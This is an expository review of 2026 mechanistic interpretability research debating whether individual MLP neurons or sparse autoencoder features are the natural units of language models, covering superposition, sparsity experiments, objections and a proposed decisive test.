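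According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons are polysemantic because a network has more features than neurons, so features have to share them. Experiments published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal, showed that training can produce this arrangement in small networks. When features share neurons, researchers have to use a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, to separate them.

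Early comparisons favoured this approach. In *autointerp finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, language models wrote descriptions of learned features, neurons and random directions. The learned features had an advantage because a threshold removed their weak activations, but they still did better than neurons and random directions after the experimenters removed the threshold. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, restate the view that a neuron contributes to several features, in ways that vary with context.

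Later tests weakened the case for sparse autoencoders. Heap and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on random networks can receive descriptions that score as well as those for trained networks. Autoencoders also lose information. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders into a single layer usually made a language model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. In the MIB benchmark, autoencoder latents were no better than ordinary neurons at isolating the variables of a proposed algorithm.

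In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as small as circuits made of autoencoder features. They also found that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject.

### The return to neurons

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026 by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, makes a broader argument. Cammarata accepts that neurons respond to varied inputs but denies that the mixtures are arbitrary. He thinks a neuron starts with one role and takes on related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things.

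The superposition account and this one predict different things about small networks. If a shortage of neurons causes polysemanticity, a smaller network should combine more unrelated features in each neuron. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1, an image classifier, across a 300-fold range in size. He reports that neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories, such as cars in general, while larger networks divided these into narrower ones, such as particular kinds of car.

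He also changed the architecture but kept the size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100 per cent in the improved version. Since the number of neurons had not changed, this is evidence that lack of space did not cause the confusion in that layer. However, a person judged whether the neurons were interpretable, which does not test what they do.

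Another argument concerns the example that first popularised superposition, in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. Cammarata, who found that circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, now points out that no later neuron recovers the car feature from those neurons. If the network were storing the feature there for later use, some later neuron should recover it.

Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of *neuron poles* in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. The two are counted separately because neurons in current models can take values of either sign and may do something different with each. Another 7 per cent of poles have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He warns that these figures depend on the threshold below which activations are ignored and on what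 counts as a single job.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed in November with experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, the experts. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations on every pass raised the model's loss by 2.9 per cent. They also traced which earlier neurons activate a neuron and which later ones use its output, and found that most neurons have either a single role or one that matters far more than the others.

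Their most demanding test is of the neuron descriptions. A language model read a neuron's description and predicted the neuron's activation at each token of a text. The experimenters then removed the neuron and inserted the predicted activations in its place. On text where the neuron is highly active, this repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage caused by removing it. The predictions also distinguished text that activates the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy, but this test is easier because a vague description of the topic might pass it. The insertion test shows that a description captures much of what the rest of the network uses from the neuron.

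*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what MLP neurons add to the residual stream rather than what activates them. An active neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector. If the neuron served two unrelated features, that vector should contain a part of both, so the neuron would add both at once.

Shone and Dunlap read these vectors with the Jacobian lens and tested the readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They found two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases, and a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and it adds "John" in both cases. An automatic description based only on the neuron's inputs did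 not mention the name.

The 1 per cent figure depends on how completely the lens detects the concepts in a vector, because a lens that detects only the clearest concept could make a mixed vector look as if it contained just one. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions in a text add very noisy values to the average used to build the lens, and that a corrected version more reliably shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

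Shone and Dunlap also found that facts are spread across many neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them, but the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, but are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

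### Objections to the neuron results

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post by a pseudonymous group, repeated the sparsity experiment on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The group fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9 per cent and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. The table gives the results for models without experts.

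| Family | Model sizes | Neurons kept per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The share of neurons that a model needs fell as models grew in all four families, from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent in Gemma 3, but the number of neurons rose. A complete account of how the largest Gemma 3 model processes one token would therefore have to mention hundreds of thousands of neurons. That is a serious practical difficulty, but it does not show that neurons are poor units. A larger model may do more on each token, and the same difficulty would arise with learned features.

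The group also criticised how Tigges and colleagues counted active neurons. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has one expert that processes every token, and the original experiment left it intact. With that expert included, the model had kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons rather than 7.8 per cent. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share it needed to 12 per cent.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert's neurons receive only the tokens sent to that expert, so even an unselective neuron will respond to a narrow range of tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet tried this on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, whose router depends less on which token it receives.

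The 2.9 per cent figure needs interpretation. Bushnaq criticised autoencoders because a small change in loss can correspond to a large reduction in training compute. If that standard applies to learned features, it should also apply to removing weak neurons.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that an account is most valuable in unfamiliar situations, and asks for tests on nonsense text, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Weak activations might matter more on such inputs than on ordinary text.

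### An experiment that could decide

The two sides may each be right about a different part of the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, which needs compression much more, but not in the MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. This would explain why researchers can interpret many neurons directly but still need learned directions to study the residual stream. It would also leave neuron-based accounts with a problem. Turner and colleagues point out that because many signals share the residual stream's limited space, two components can appear strongly connected through it even when the connection is useless or harmful to the model.

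In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one steering vector that produced four different behaviours at four strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one. A learned direction therefore need not stand for one concept at every strength. Because Hewitt trained these vectors to have such effects, they might push the network into states it never reaches normally, as learned directions sometimes do in distributed alignment search. The result is a reason for caution when interpreting any direction by its effects, including the fixed vector that a neuron writes.

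A direct test would compare neurons, transcoder features and random directions in one model on one set of texts. The experimenter would keep the same number of units of each kind on every token, remove the rest and measure the loss. Random directions show how much of the neurons' sparsity would appear with any set of units, and Tigges and colleagues include such baselines. If neurons are the natural units, they should do much better than random directions, and transcoder features should do little better than neurons. If neurons are in superposition, keeping a few features should give as low a loss as keeping many neurons.

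Sparsity alone cannot show which account is right, because a unit can be rarely active and still mix unrelated functions. Experiments should therefore also remove single units and check for side effects. Removing the neuron that adds "John" should mainly impair predictions of that name and related names, unless the neuron is in superposition. In that case, removing it should also damage predictions unrelated to its description, and removing a well-chosen learned feature should do less of this damage. The test would need to include unusual texts and compare units with equally large effects on the behaviour in their descriptions, since a weaker unit will have fewer side effects whatever it represents.
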